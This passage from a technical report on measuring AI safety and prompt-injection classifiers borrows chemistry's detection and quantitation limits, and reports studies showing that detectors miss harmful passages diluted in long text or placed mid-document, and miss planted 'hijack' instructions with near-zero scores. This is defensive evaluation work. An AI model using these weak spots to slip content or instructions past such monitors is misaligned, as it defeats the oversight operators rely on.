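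Adjusting the threshold can't prevent every false alarm, because some harmless texts get the highest possible score. *Parallax* (2026) ran 50 legitimate actions by a software agent, such as writing files and sending emails, through a security system that included an injection classifier. The classifier flagged 14 of them with a confidence of 1.00, so no threshold could let those actions through and still flag anything. It had learned from the text of prompt injections, which looks quite different from agent actions. The developers sent the affected types of action to a second evaluator that considers context, and the system then blocked none of the 50.

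### Harmless prompts in other words

A blank set can also be too narrow in its wording. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) tested five production classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

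Punjabi's remedy, paraphrase-conformal calibration, gives each prompt its own threshold. The method scores a harmless prompt and its paraphrases, ranks the scores, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share can exceed it. With the original and 19 paraphrases, flagging only the top-ranked version corresponds to a permitted share of 5%. The guarantee requires the versions to be exchangeable, meaning each is equally likely to take any rank. The method needs only the classifier's scores, so an outsider can apply it to a commercial product. Punjabi also offers a variant that uses a separate calibration set and is easier to deploy.

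After recalibration, the classifiers flagged 11% to 23% of harmless content. Detection on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, had ranged from 36% to 100%, but it fell after recalibration. Llama Guard 4 detected 42% of the requests, and the other four detected 10% to 14%, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless prompts. Their default detection rates had depended on thresholds that also flagged many harmless texts.

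The harmless prompts behind these figures came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of prompts that sound dangerous but are not, so the figures do not describe ordinary traffic. A threshold set only on such prompts would be stricter than most operators need and would reduce detection. It makes more sense to set the threshold on representative traffic and report the false-positive rate on difficult prompts separately.

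A developer can also make a classifier less sensitive to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained six open classifiers to score paraphrases consistently. Scores then varied about 58% less between paraphrases, and benchmark accuracy rose by about 2.5% on average.

### Setting the threshold again after an update

A threshold can also fail when the software changes, even if the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. They set each probe's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, updated the underlying model, and scored the same prompts again.

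In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, because an update that shifts all the scores together doesn't change their ranking. Across the layers of the models in the study's first phase, a check that estimated the false-positive rate from stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 1.9%.

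Correcting the threshold is simple if the developer has kept the harmless prompts used to set it. In the first nine comparisons, Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored or fresh harmless prompts, which brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Berlin builds this correction into each release by converting raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.5 always corresponds to a 0.1% false-positive rate, so customers can keep their settings when the detector changes.

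Some operators also run a monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of scores drifts. The monitor needs representative blanks too. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that one monitor's false alarms rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic unless it was recalibrated on such traffic.

### Choosing α when attacks are rare

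The right value of α, the false-positive rate, depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, the detector catches 90% of attacks, and α is 1%. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless texts. The detector flags 90 of the attacks and 9,999 of the harmless texts. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged inputs are attacks, or about 1 in 112.

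In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The following table keeps the base rate at one in 10,000 and detection at 90%:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
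| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

The base rate here is an assumption, and it matters as much as the false-positive rate. If one input in 100 were an attack, 48% of the flags at a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. Bista and colleagues simulated an inbox in which 2% of emails were malicious. Their best detector had a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and 78% of its flags were correct.

The table also makes strict settings look better than they are, because a real detector catches fewer attacks as its threshold rises. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, MTK on Llama-2 detected 57.0% of attacks at a nominal 5% false-positive rate but only 12.5% at 1%. None of the detectors that use a model's internal signals averaged more than 41.6% detection at 1%, and their detection rates varied widely between attack families.

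IUPAC's default for α is 5%, though Currie notes that particular circumstances may call for stricter control. A laboratory that tests 100 clean samples at 5% can expect five false positives. If random error caused them, most will come back clean when the laboratory measures those samples again. A chat service that screens a million harmless inputs at 5% gets about 50,000 false alarms, and rescoring those texts with the same detector will usually flag them again. A person or another system then has to review them, or the service has to refuse 50,000 harmless requests.

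How strict α should be therefore depends on what a flag triggers. In Anthropic's two-stage design, a flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to a stronger one, so a 5% false-positive rate might be acceptable there. Refusing a request calls for a much lower rate. Berlin's example policy alerts at 1% and blocks at 0.1%. Cunningham and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of production traffic, a hundredth of the 5% default in chemistry. Even if all those refusals were mistakes, there would be only 500 per million exchanges. By Berlin's planning rule, a developer would need about 128,000 harmless texts to confirm a false-positive rate that low to within 25%.

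Berlin advises fixing the false-positive rate. An operator might prefer to fix the share of flags that are real, since that determines how much of the reviewers' time is wasted, but estimating that share depends on counting attacks, which are few and keep changing, so the estimate will be poor. Harmless traffic is plentiful and fairly stable, and a developer can measure the false-positive rate on harmless text alone. Each operator can then apply the formula above with its own estimate of how often attacks occur.

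## Measuring how detection falls as an attack gets fainter

Once the threshold is set, a developer can measure how strong an attack must be before the detector flags it. Currie's formula calculates the equivalent limit for an instrument from the spread of its readings, but some laboratory methods, such as a DNA test for pork in meat products, give only a yes or no. For these, analysts prepare samples at several known concentrations, count the positive results at each, and fit a curve to the counts. A detector's flag is also a yes or no, so the same procedure works with payload share in place of concentration.

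### The probability-of-detection curve

ISO's *Reproducibility of the level of detection (LOD) of binary methods* (2023), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization, defines three terms:

- The rate of detection is the share of positive results when a laboratory tests one sample several times.
- The probability of detection (POD) is the underlying chance of a positive result for a given type of sample at a given concentration. The observed rate is an estimate of it.
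- The level of detection (LOD) is the concentration from which on the POD does not fall below a chosen value. LOD50 uses 50% and LOD95 uses 95%.

Currie's detection limit, with the chance of a miss at 5%, is also an LOD95. The definition includes the words "from which on" so that a lucky result at one strength does not set the limit. If a detector flagged 96% of attacks at a payload share of 5%, 90% at a share of 10% and 97% at a share of 20%, its LOD95 would lie between 10% and 20%.

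The first definition needs a change for text. Rescoring the same document adds no information, so each repeat has to use a different payload in a different document. The probability of detection (POD) is then an average over those texts.

ISO fits the results with an S-shaped curve that has four parameters:

POD = H + (L − H) / (1 + (x/C)^B)

Here x is the concentration, or the payload share for a detector. L is the lowest probability of detection, which the curve approaches as x falls to zero. H is the highest, which it approaches as x grows. C is the strength at which the POD is halfway between L and H, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (The full version also shifts C for each laboratory taking part.)

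For a detector, L is the false-positive rate on the host text alone, and H is close to the detection rate on attacks with no host text around them. Rearranging the formula gives the limit for any chosen probability p:

LOD = C × ((p − L) / (H − p))^(1/B)

If L is 0 and H is 100%, LOD50 is simply C. LOD95 depends heavily on H, as an invented detector shows. Suppose L is 1%, C is a payload share of 5%, and B is 2:

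| Highest POD (H) | LOD50 | LOD95 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5.1% | 28% |
| 96% | 5.2% | 48% |
| 94% | 5.3% | None |

LOD50 barely changes, but LOD95 rises from 28% to 48%. It then becomes undefined, because a detector that misses 6% of undiluted attacks can't catch 95% of diluted ones.

ISO asks for at least four test strengths and prefers five. The weakest and strongest should be extreme enough that going further would not change the probability of detection (POD). At least two should give positive results between 20% and 80% of the time, because the curve is steep there.

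### Two laboratory examples

*Collaborative ring trial of two real-time PCR assays* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) tested a method for detecting pig DNA in meat products. Thirteen laboratories each ran six tests at each of seven concentrations, giving 78 results per concentration. The last column below shows the calculated share of tests that would contain at least one copy of the DNA if copies were scattered randomly through the liquid.

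| Average copies per test | Positive results out of 78 | Rate of detection | Tests expected to contain a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 78 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 72 | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 49 | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 38.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9.0% | 9.5% |

All 78 tests at 20 copies were also positive. Wang and colleagues reported LOD95 in two ways. The lowest tested concentration with at least 95% positive results was 5 copies, while a fitted curve put LOD95 at 3.1 copies. The first figure is higher because the laboratories tested nothing between 2 and 5 copies. The curve estimates detection in that range, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the curve's assumed shape.

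There is good reason to trust the curve's shape in this case, because the method detects nearly every sample that contains any pig DNA, so the curve mostly reflects the chance that a diluted sample contains none. No similar theory predicts how a classifier responds to a diluted jailbreak. A developer should therefore plot the observed rates, with their margins of error, beside the fitted curve. *Development of Fit-for-Purpose, High Quality Proficiency Samples for Interlaboratory Evaluation* presents a test for the H5N1 bird flu virus this way, with separate curves for milk and saline because the detection limits differ.

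*Validation of a lateral flow assay* (Khan, Safavieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works more like a text detector. A scanner reads the strength of a line on a test strip, and a threshold turns the reading into a yes or no. The test looks for domoic acid, a shellfish toxin, and should be positive at 15 milligrams per kilogram or more. Khan and colleagues added known amounts of toxin to clean mussels and scallops, at six levels from 0 to 30 milligrams per kilogram. The test flagged 98.3% of the samples above 15 and 18.3% of those below it. The 18.3% combines samples at 10 milligrams per kilogram with samples containing no added toxin, although a positive result means something different for each. A curve showing the detection rate at each toxin level would separate them.

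The number of tests limits how confidently a developer can state an LOD95. To show with 95% confidence that the POD at a given attack strength is at least 95%, the developer needs 59 tests with no misses, or 93 with one miss.

### Harmful passages in harmless text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports the closest published equivalent for text detectors. Its benchmark, SafetyNIAH ("Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack"), embeds short harmful and harmless passages from 17 existing test sets in Wikipedia text. The resulting texts have eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, with the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points between. Chen and colleagues first removed any Wikipedia text that at least one of a set of detectors flagged as unsafe, so that the surrounding text would not trigger detections itself.

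They tested 13 models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting, which made 15 detectors in total. With the strict setting for those two, the 13 models detected on average 76.0% of harmful passages at 256 words but only 25.1% at 32,768 words.

Detection also fell as payload share decreased. When the harmful passage made up at least half of the text, the detectors flagged 73.7% of harmful prompts and 83.5% of harmful responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they flagged 31.7% and 33.6%.

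The payload's position affects detection even when its share of the prompt stays the same. In prompts of 256 words, the average detection rate was 6.7 percentage points higher for passages at the start or end than for those in between. At 16,384 words, the difference was 30.9 points. A developer who always adds the payload at the end of a document may therefore overestimate detection.

### Separating dilution from length

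As the host text grows, the payload makes up a smaller share of the input, and the input gets longer. Either change could reduce detection. A detector might have trouble with any very long text, for example because the text exceeds the length the model can read.

Chen and colleagues used a control to separate the effect of dilution from the effect of length. They repeated each harmful passage until it filled the whole text, so the input grew but the harmful share stayed at 100%. Average detection fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768, a drop of 17.9 points. With Wikipedia text as the filler, the drop was 50.9 points. If the two effects add up, dilution accounts for about two-thirds of the 50.9-point drop and length for the rest.

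That split is approximate because the control changes more than the share. A text that repeats one harmful request hundreds of times gives the detector hundreds of chances to flag it, and looks unlike any ordinary document. A long attack with little repetition might be harder to detect.

A second experiment also points to dilution. Six of the detectors flagged 47.8% of harmful texts between 8,192 and 32,768 words long. When Chen and colleagues hid everything except the harmful passage, the figure rose to 70.2%. When they showed only an equally short piece of the host text, it fell to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helps only if the harmful part remains. The 24.0% also matters when interpreting L, because it means these detectors flagged about a quarter of the inputs even when no harmful passage was visible.

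In all six models, the researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the verdict. Attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts, but it did not fall in the control.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, found a similar effect in three general-purpose language models. They gave each model a numbered list of sentences and asked which were harmful. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences. Adding sentences also made the input longer, but in another experiment they held the length fixed and varied only the harmful share, from 5% to 50%. Detection rose with the harmful share at each length they tested.

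Detection can also fall on long text for reasons other than dilution. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a detector that compares a language model's internal state after reading a prompt with its states after 100 reference prompts. On harmful content, its average AUROC was 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554, barely better than guessing, for those above 1,000. The reference prompts were all short, and using longer ones for the long inputs raised AUROC to 0.722. Much of the loss here came from the choice of reference prompts, but a developer who saw only the drop in AUROC could have attributed all of it to dilution.

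### Limits from the published results

The SafetyNIAH results are detailed enough to estimate detection limits. Longer host text makes the attack fainter, so the limit is the longest text in which a detector still catches half of the harmful passages.

The detection rate of WildGuard, an open detector from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 76.3% at 1,024 words to 13.7% at 4,096, so it crossed 50% somewhere in between. Because the tested lengths double at each step, it is natural to interpolate on the logarithm of length. The 50% mark lies (76.3 − 50) / (76.3 − 13.7) = 0.42 of the way from the first result to the second. Since 4,096 is four times 1,024, the estimated crossing point is 1,024 × 4^0.42, or about 1,800 words.

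The same method gives the limits below. The false-positive rates are for harmless passages in 256-word texts.

| Detector | Detected at 256 words | Detected at 32,768 words | Length at which detection falls to 50% | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 68.9% | Stays above 50% | 19% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 50.3% | Stays above 50% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 87.9% | 33.5% | About 22,000 words | 15% |
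| WildGuard | 86.4% | 0.1% | About 1,800 words | 16% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 14.5% | About 560 words | 8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose | 56.5% | 10.3% | About 540 words | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 0.0% | Starts below 50% | 4% |

These are rough estimates. Each length has about 1,100 different harmful passages, so a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points. PolyGuard detected 50.3% at the longest length, but its true rate could easily be below 50%. The limits also can't be converted exactly into payload shares, because the passages differ in length. For example, a 100-word passage makes up about 5.6% of an 1,800-word text.

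None of the 15 detectors reached 95% at any published length, so none has an LOD95 on this test. The highest was PolyGuard, with 91.9% at 256 words. Detection in the control, which had no host text, averaged only 85.4% at the same length, so dilution is not the main reason; the curve's H is too low. Any claim that one of these detectors reliably catches such passages above a certain share would be false.

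A developer in this position can still publish the curve. ISO's *Molecular biomarker analysis* (2019), an earlier specification for yes/no tests on food, validates methods by the probability of detection (POD) and its precision, without relying on a detection limit.

WildGuard's result also depends on how the testers counted unreadable verdicts. At 32,768 words, it failed to give a readable verdict on 39.7% of all texts. Chen and colleagues counted these failures as misses on harmful texts and as false alarms on harmless ones. An operator who blocks texts without a readable verdict would catch more attacks than the table shows, and one who lets them through would get fewer false alarms. The test report should state which rule the testers used.

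### Why the false-positive rate must match

Classifiers' detection limits can be compared fairly only at the same false-positive rate, and SafetyNIAH does not hold that rate fixed. PolyGuard has the highest detection rate at 256 words, but it also flags a third of the harmless passages. ShieldGemma detects fewer than half as many attacks but flags only 4% of the harmless passages. The table alone cannot show which would detect more attacks at the same false-positive rate.

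Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict setting flags controversial text, and its loose setting lets it through. Switching between the two settings, with no change to the model, shifts the 50% limit between about 540 words and about 22,000, a factor of 40.

The false-positive rate can also change with text length within one setting. For the strict version, it fell from 15% at 256 words to 5% at 32,768. Part of the apparent loss of sensitivity therefore arises because the classifier flags long texts less often in general, which a lower threshold for those texts might partly reverse. WildGuard's false-positive rate instead rose from 16% to 43%, mostly because of its unreadable answers.

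A developer can avoid these problems by building the comparison into the test:

1. Choose payloads of one kind, and place each in host texts of at least five lengths. Vary the position.
2. At each length, set the threshold on harmless documents of that length, so that the false-positive rate is the same throughout.
3. Test the payloads alone, to estimate H, and repeat them to fill the longest text as a control for length.
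4. Plot the detection rate against payload share with its margin of error, and fit the curve.
5. Report LOD50 and LOD95 with the false-positive rate, or state that the detector never reaches them.

Step 2 requires a numerical score, but many of these detectors output their verdicts as words. For six of them, Chen and colleagues calculated how strongly the model favoured the unsafe verdict over the safe one. A developer could use that margin as the score.

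### Cutting a text into windows

Some detectors already split long texts into windows, which can counter dilution. Suppose a 50-word payload makes up 0.5% of a 10,000-word document. If the software cuts the document into 40 windows of 250 words and the payload falls inside one of them, it makes up 20% of that window. The software flags the document if the detector flags any window.

The cost, as with Prompt Guard 2's segments, is that false alarms add up. For N independent windows, each with a probability p of a false alarm, the document's probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 1% per window, 40 windows give 33% per document. To keep the document's rate at α, the rate for each window must be

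α per window = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

With 40 windows and a target false positive rate of 1% per document, the target for each window is 0.025%. A threshold that strict will miss some payloads that a looser one would catch. Splitting a document into windows therefore helps only if the payload fills enough more of its window than of the whole document to make up for the stricter threshold.

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for DeFuse, their detector for injected instructions that lie dormant until a trigger, such as the user writing "thanks". DeFuse scores overlapping windows of 15 words, starting a new one every five words, and uses the highest window score as the document's score. The researchers tested it on 500 harmless emails and 500 with an injected instruction at each of seven lengths.

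The table shows five of those lengths. The fourth column is the false-positive rate that the formula predicts if each window has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The last column is the detection rate when the threshold is just high enough to pass all 500 harmless emails of that length.

| Words | Windows in a harmless email | False positives at the default threshold of 0.5 | Predicted at 2% per window | Detected with no false positives |
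|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% | 99.2% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% | 96.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |

The formula fits well, even though overlapping windows are not independent. At the default threshold, DeFuse flagged every harmless email of 2,000 words. AUROC barely reflected these false positives, falling only from 1.0000 at 20 words to 0.9978 at 2,000.

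With a separate threshold for each length, DeFuse still caught at least 95% of the attacks. This is the best evidence here that windows can overcome dilution, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers chose each threshold on the same 500 emails they used to count false positives. Even a fresh set of 500 with no false positives would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. DeFuse had also been trained on generated instructions of the same type as the attacks.

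Results for general detectors are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues tested six general detectors by scoring texts in windows. For texts of 32,768 words, the average false-positive rate was 34.9% with 512-word windows and 75.5% with 64-word windows, compared with 14.2% for 256-word texts scored whole. Ordinary documents would probably produce more false alarms, because the researchers had already removed Wikipedia passages that detectors flagged.

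A policy that chose the window size based on text length raised the six detectors' average detection rate from 65.0% to 81.3% on NINJA, a set of harmful requests hidden in text written by a language model. The same policy raised the false-positive rate on SafetyNIAH from 16.9% to 29.4%, so some of the extra detections came from flagging more text of every kind. It also took almost three times as much computation for the longest texts.

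In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with prompt injections in long papers, résumés, code changes and email threads. Most of the nine detectors they tested either missed many injections or flagged many clean documents. On synthetic papers, for example, Prompt Guard 2 missed none of the injections but flagged 75% of the clean papers, while the first Prompt Guard flagged only 4% of the clean papers but missed 62% of the injections. Cutting documents into smaller segments reduced misses but increased false alarms, and no segment size gave any detector a good balance. A developer who changes the segment size should therefore reset the threshold and measure both error rates again on whole documents.

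Windows can also separate pieces of evidence that only make sense together. Overlapping windows can fix this when a payload is split across a boundary, but evidence spread across a document is harder to handle. Ronchetti found that scoring long harmful prompts in 256-token steps raised AUROC from 0.722 to 0.828. But when the task was to check whether an answer agreed with a long passage before it, the same change lowered AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562, because the answer came at the end and the earlier steps contained no answer to check.

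Chen and colleagues' policy solves part of this problem by scoring the whole text first. If the detector flags the text, that result is final, and the software scores windows only for texts that pass. This gives the detector one chance to catch an attack spread across several windows, but every false alarm from the first pass also stands.

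## When a score can be read as a quantity

Detection limits apply to yes-or-no results. Some operators also read a detector's score as the probability that a text is an attack. In chemistry, a method must meet a stricter standard, expressed as the quantitation limit, before its results can be treated as quantities.

Currie's quantitation limit is the amount at which the standard deviation of the results falls to a chosen share of the true amount, 10% by default. If the standard deviation is the same at every amount, this limit is about three times the detection limit. In the apple-juice example, the standard deviation at the detection limit is 30% of the true amount. The laboratory can tell that the pesticide is there, but its estimate could easily be a third too high or too low.

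Some methods never reach a quantitation limit. Suppose the standard deviation is σ for a blank and rises by k for each unit of the substance. The limit L then has to satisfy L = 10(σ + kL), which gives

L = 10σ / (1 − 10k)

If k is 0.1 or more, no amount is large enough. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random spread, but Currie warns that it does not reduce systematic error.

### Calibration as the counterpart

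For detectors, most of the error is systematic. A detector usually gives the same text the same score, so the spread over repeats is zero. The detector would therefore meet the 10% standard at any payload share, even if its scores were misleading. The score also doesn't estimate an amount, since doubling the payload share may not double the score.

Calibration is the nearest counterpart to the quantitation limit. A detector is calibrated if about 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are attacks, and every other score matches the share of attacks in the same way. Testers can check this only on groups of inputs, because a single input is either an attack or not.

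The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the inputs into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of attacks, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin. Suppose one bin has 900 inputs with an average score of 0.02, and 3% of them are attacks. Another bin has 100 inputs with an average score of 0.90, and 70% of them are attacks. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.20, so the error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029.

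Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration error by comparing a model's confidence in its verdicts with how often those verdicts are right. They tested nine detectors on public test sets and found that most were overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%, and they note that people typically consider anything above 10% poor. The first Llama Guard's error ranged from 9.0% on one set of prompts to 68.1% on another. Liu and colleagues left out commercial moderation services because users cannot simply interpret their scores as probabilities. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report lower average errors for some newer detectors, with 8.75% for their own LLaDA-Guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard.

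Operators rely on low scores when they let text through, but low scores take the most data to check. If a share p of the inputs in a bin are attacks, a tester needs about 100(1 − p)/p inputs from that bin to estimate p with a relative standard deviation of 10%, the chemists' convention. That is 25 inputs at p = 0.8, 9,900 at 0.01 and 99,900 at 0.001.

### Why a probability needs a base rate

LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely a text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, and takes the ratio. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence and does not depend on how common unsafe texts are. Converting it into a probability requires an assumption about how common they are, and Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

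Under that assumption, a score of 0.8 means the evidence favours "unsafe" by 4 to 1. If only one input in 10,000 is unsafe, the probability that an input with that score is unsafe is 4 / (4 + 9,999), or 0.04%. Even at a score of 0.99, the probability is only about 1%. A developer who describes a detector as calibrated should therefore state the share of attacks in the test data, so that users can adjust the scores for their own traffic.

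### Missed attacks with scores near zero

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas examined the scores that detectors give to the attacks they miss. The study covered ProtectAI-v2 and the 86M- and 22M-parameter versions of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on 399 harmless direct prompts, then kept it fixed on five test sets: direct injections, jailbreaks, two sets of instructions planted in documents, and harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. One of the planted sets contained scams and misinformation. The other, the "hijack" set, contained instructions that change the model's output without harmful wording, such as requests to answer in code or another language.

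The severity measure S is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. If a detector misses three attacks with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, S is 0.98. A value near 1 means the detector gave its missed attacks scores close to zero.

S stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were at least ten misses to average, while miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. The table shows some of the results. "Pooled" calibration error covers all inputs, and the last column covers only the attacks, which should ideally all score 1.

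| Detector | Attacks | Miss rate | S | Pooled error | Error on attacks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Jailbreaks | 1.0% | Too few misses | 0.028 | 0.059 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Direct injections | 53.2% | 0.999 | 0.302 | 0.766 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Planted scams and misinformation | 21.7% | 0.998 | 0.062 | 0.907 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Planted hijacks | 69.3% | 0.998 | 0.159 | 0.997 |
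| Prompt Guard 2 22M | Planted scams and misinformation | 90.0% | 0.996 | 0.066 | 0.982 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Planted hijacks | 69.3% | 0.993 | 0.239 | 0.850 |

S is high partly by definition. A missed attack is one that scores below the threshold t, so S cannot fall below 1 − t. The threshold for Prompt Guard 2 86M was 0.004, so its S had to be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that missed attacks scored below the thresholds by a factor of two to thirty.

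*From Detection to Decision* provides a better test because its threshold was 0.5, so S could have been as low as 0.5. The 39,119 attacks that Prompt Guard 2 86M missed had an average score of 0.0107, which makes S about 0.989. Low thresholds alone therefore do not explain the pattern.

Some of the planted instructions may fall outside Meta's narrow definition of an attack, so Biswas ran them all on two language models with no other defence. About 41% worked on the larger model, and Prompt Guard 2 86M had missed 60% of those. Its low scores were therefore not evidence that the text was safe to pass on, whether or not the instructions met Meta's definition.

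### How rare attacks disappear from a pooled error

The pooled error of 0.062 comes from a test with 60 attacks among 838 inputs. Suppose the detector gives one of those attacks a score near zero, so that it lands in a bin of n inputs. It raises the share of attacks in that bin by 1/n. The bin's weight in the pooled error is n/N, where N is the number of all inputs, so the attack adds at most 1/N. A set of m missed attacks adds at most

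m / N

The 13 attacks the detector missed could add no more than 13/838, or about 0.016, to a score averaged over all 838 inputs. If additional harmless inputs brought the total to 100,000, the same 13 misses could add no more than 0.00013. S would not change, because it leaves out harmless inputs.

The effect reverses when attacks are common. In *From Detection to Decision*, 88% of inputs were attacks, and the same Prompt Guard model had a pooled error of 0.821, almost exactly the share of all inputs that were missed attacks (82.2%). The attacks differed between the two studies, but much of the gap between 0.062 and 0.821 comes from the mix of attacks and benign inputs.

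A pooled error can mislead even when the test set is balanced. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose models as content moderators on a set that was half harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest pooled error, 0.127, but missed the most harmful items, 54%. Calculating the error separately for harmful and harmless items exposed such problems. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of harmless items, had an error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, 2026) notes that, in general, the pooled error can stay small however large the risk from overconfidence.

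The error on attacks alone also has a weakness, because a high figure can mean that the probabilities are wrong, that the detector cannot tell attacks from harmless text, or both. A detector that gave all 838 inputs a score of 0.072, the true share of attacks, would be perfectly calibrated, with a pooled error of zero, but it could not tell attacks from harmless text. Its error on attacks alone would be 0.928, slightly worse than Prompt Guard's 0.907. Developers should report this error beside the miss rate and the pooled error.

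### What recalibration can fix

Temperature scaling is a common way to recalibrate a detector. The developer converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant fitted on labelled data, and converts back. The order of the scores stays the same. Hu found that temperature scaling cut the models' calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts.

In *From Detection to Decision*, temperature scaling raised the average score of Prompt Guard 2 86M's missed attacks from 0.0107 to 0.2869. S, which is one minus that average, therefore fell from 0.989 to 0.713, but the detector still missed the same 39,119 attacks at the 0.5 threshold. A developer could lower S this way without catching more attacks, so S means little without the miss rate.

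Recalibration may also fail on new data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (2026) used one collection of chest X-rays to fit temperature scaling to models, then tested them on another collection. Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings. The fitted constants had pushed scores towards the extremes, so a detector whose scores needed the opposite correction might behave differently.

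### Uses that fail and uses that remain

These results rule out treating a low score as proof of safety. How much an unflagged result should reassure an operator depends on both error rates:

odds of an attack after a pass = odds before × miss rate / (1 − false-positive rate)

Biswas's figures imply that a pass from Prompt Guard 2 86M multiplies the odds of a jailbreak by 0.012, to about an eightieth. For planted hijacks, the factor is 0.81, so a pass hardly changes the odds. For ProtectAI-v2 on hijacks, the factor is 1.15. That detector flagged harmless documents more often than attacks, so a pass slightly raises the odds that a document is an attack.

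Sending only "uncertain" inputs to a reviewer is also unsafe against such attacks. OpenAI suggests using its moderation results to route requests for review, and an operator might choose those with middling scores. A missed attack that scores 0.001 would then never reach the reviewer. In *From Detection to Decision*, bringing the miss rate down to 1% would have required sending 91.9% of inputs to a second model, starting with those Prompt Guard 2 86M was least sure about. The figure is so high partly because most inputs in the test were missed attacks. Even with a reviewer that caught everything, a perfect choice of inputs would have required sending about 81%, and a random choice about 99%. Choosing by score was better than choosing at random, but not by enough to make selective review practical.

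Sending the least confident verdicts to review can work on more familiar material. Hu found that it lowered the error rate on the remaining verdicts for every model, though by different amounts. Scores can also rank cases well when they are poorly calibrated. Biswas tested a general-purpose language model as a detector, and it missed 80.5% of the hijacks with an S of 1.000. Yet its AUROC on them was 0.909, so reviewers who started with the highest scores, including those below the threshold, would have found many of the attacks early. The AUROC was 0.625 for Prompt Guard 2 86M and 0.424 for ProtectAI-v2, which is worse than guessing. Operators should therefore rank cases by score only for kinds of attack on which someone has tested the ranking.

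Even if a score is not calibrated, an operator can still use it to flag texts above a threshold with known error rates, or compare it with scores on harmless text. "Only 1% of harmless emails score this high" remains true even if the score is a poor probability, provided the harmless emails used for the comparison resemble the operator's own.

### Keeping results below the limit

Chemists have argued over a practice similar to hiding a classifier's unreliable low scores and returning only "safe" or "flagged". The Analytical Methods Committee's *What should be done with results below the detection limit* (2001) ranks the ways to report a low result. The best is the measured value with its uncertainty, since a reader can derive all the others from it. Next is substituting zero or a fraction of the limit, which is somewhat better than reporting "less than the limit". "Not detected" is the worst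 because it contains hardly any information.

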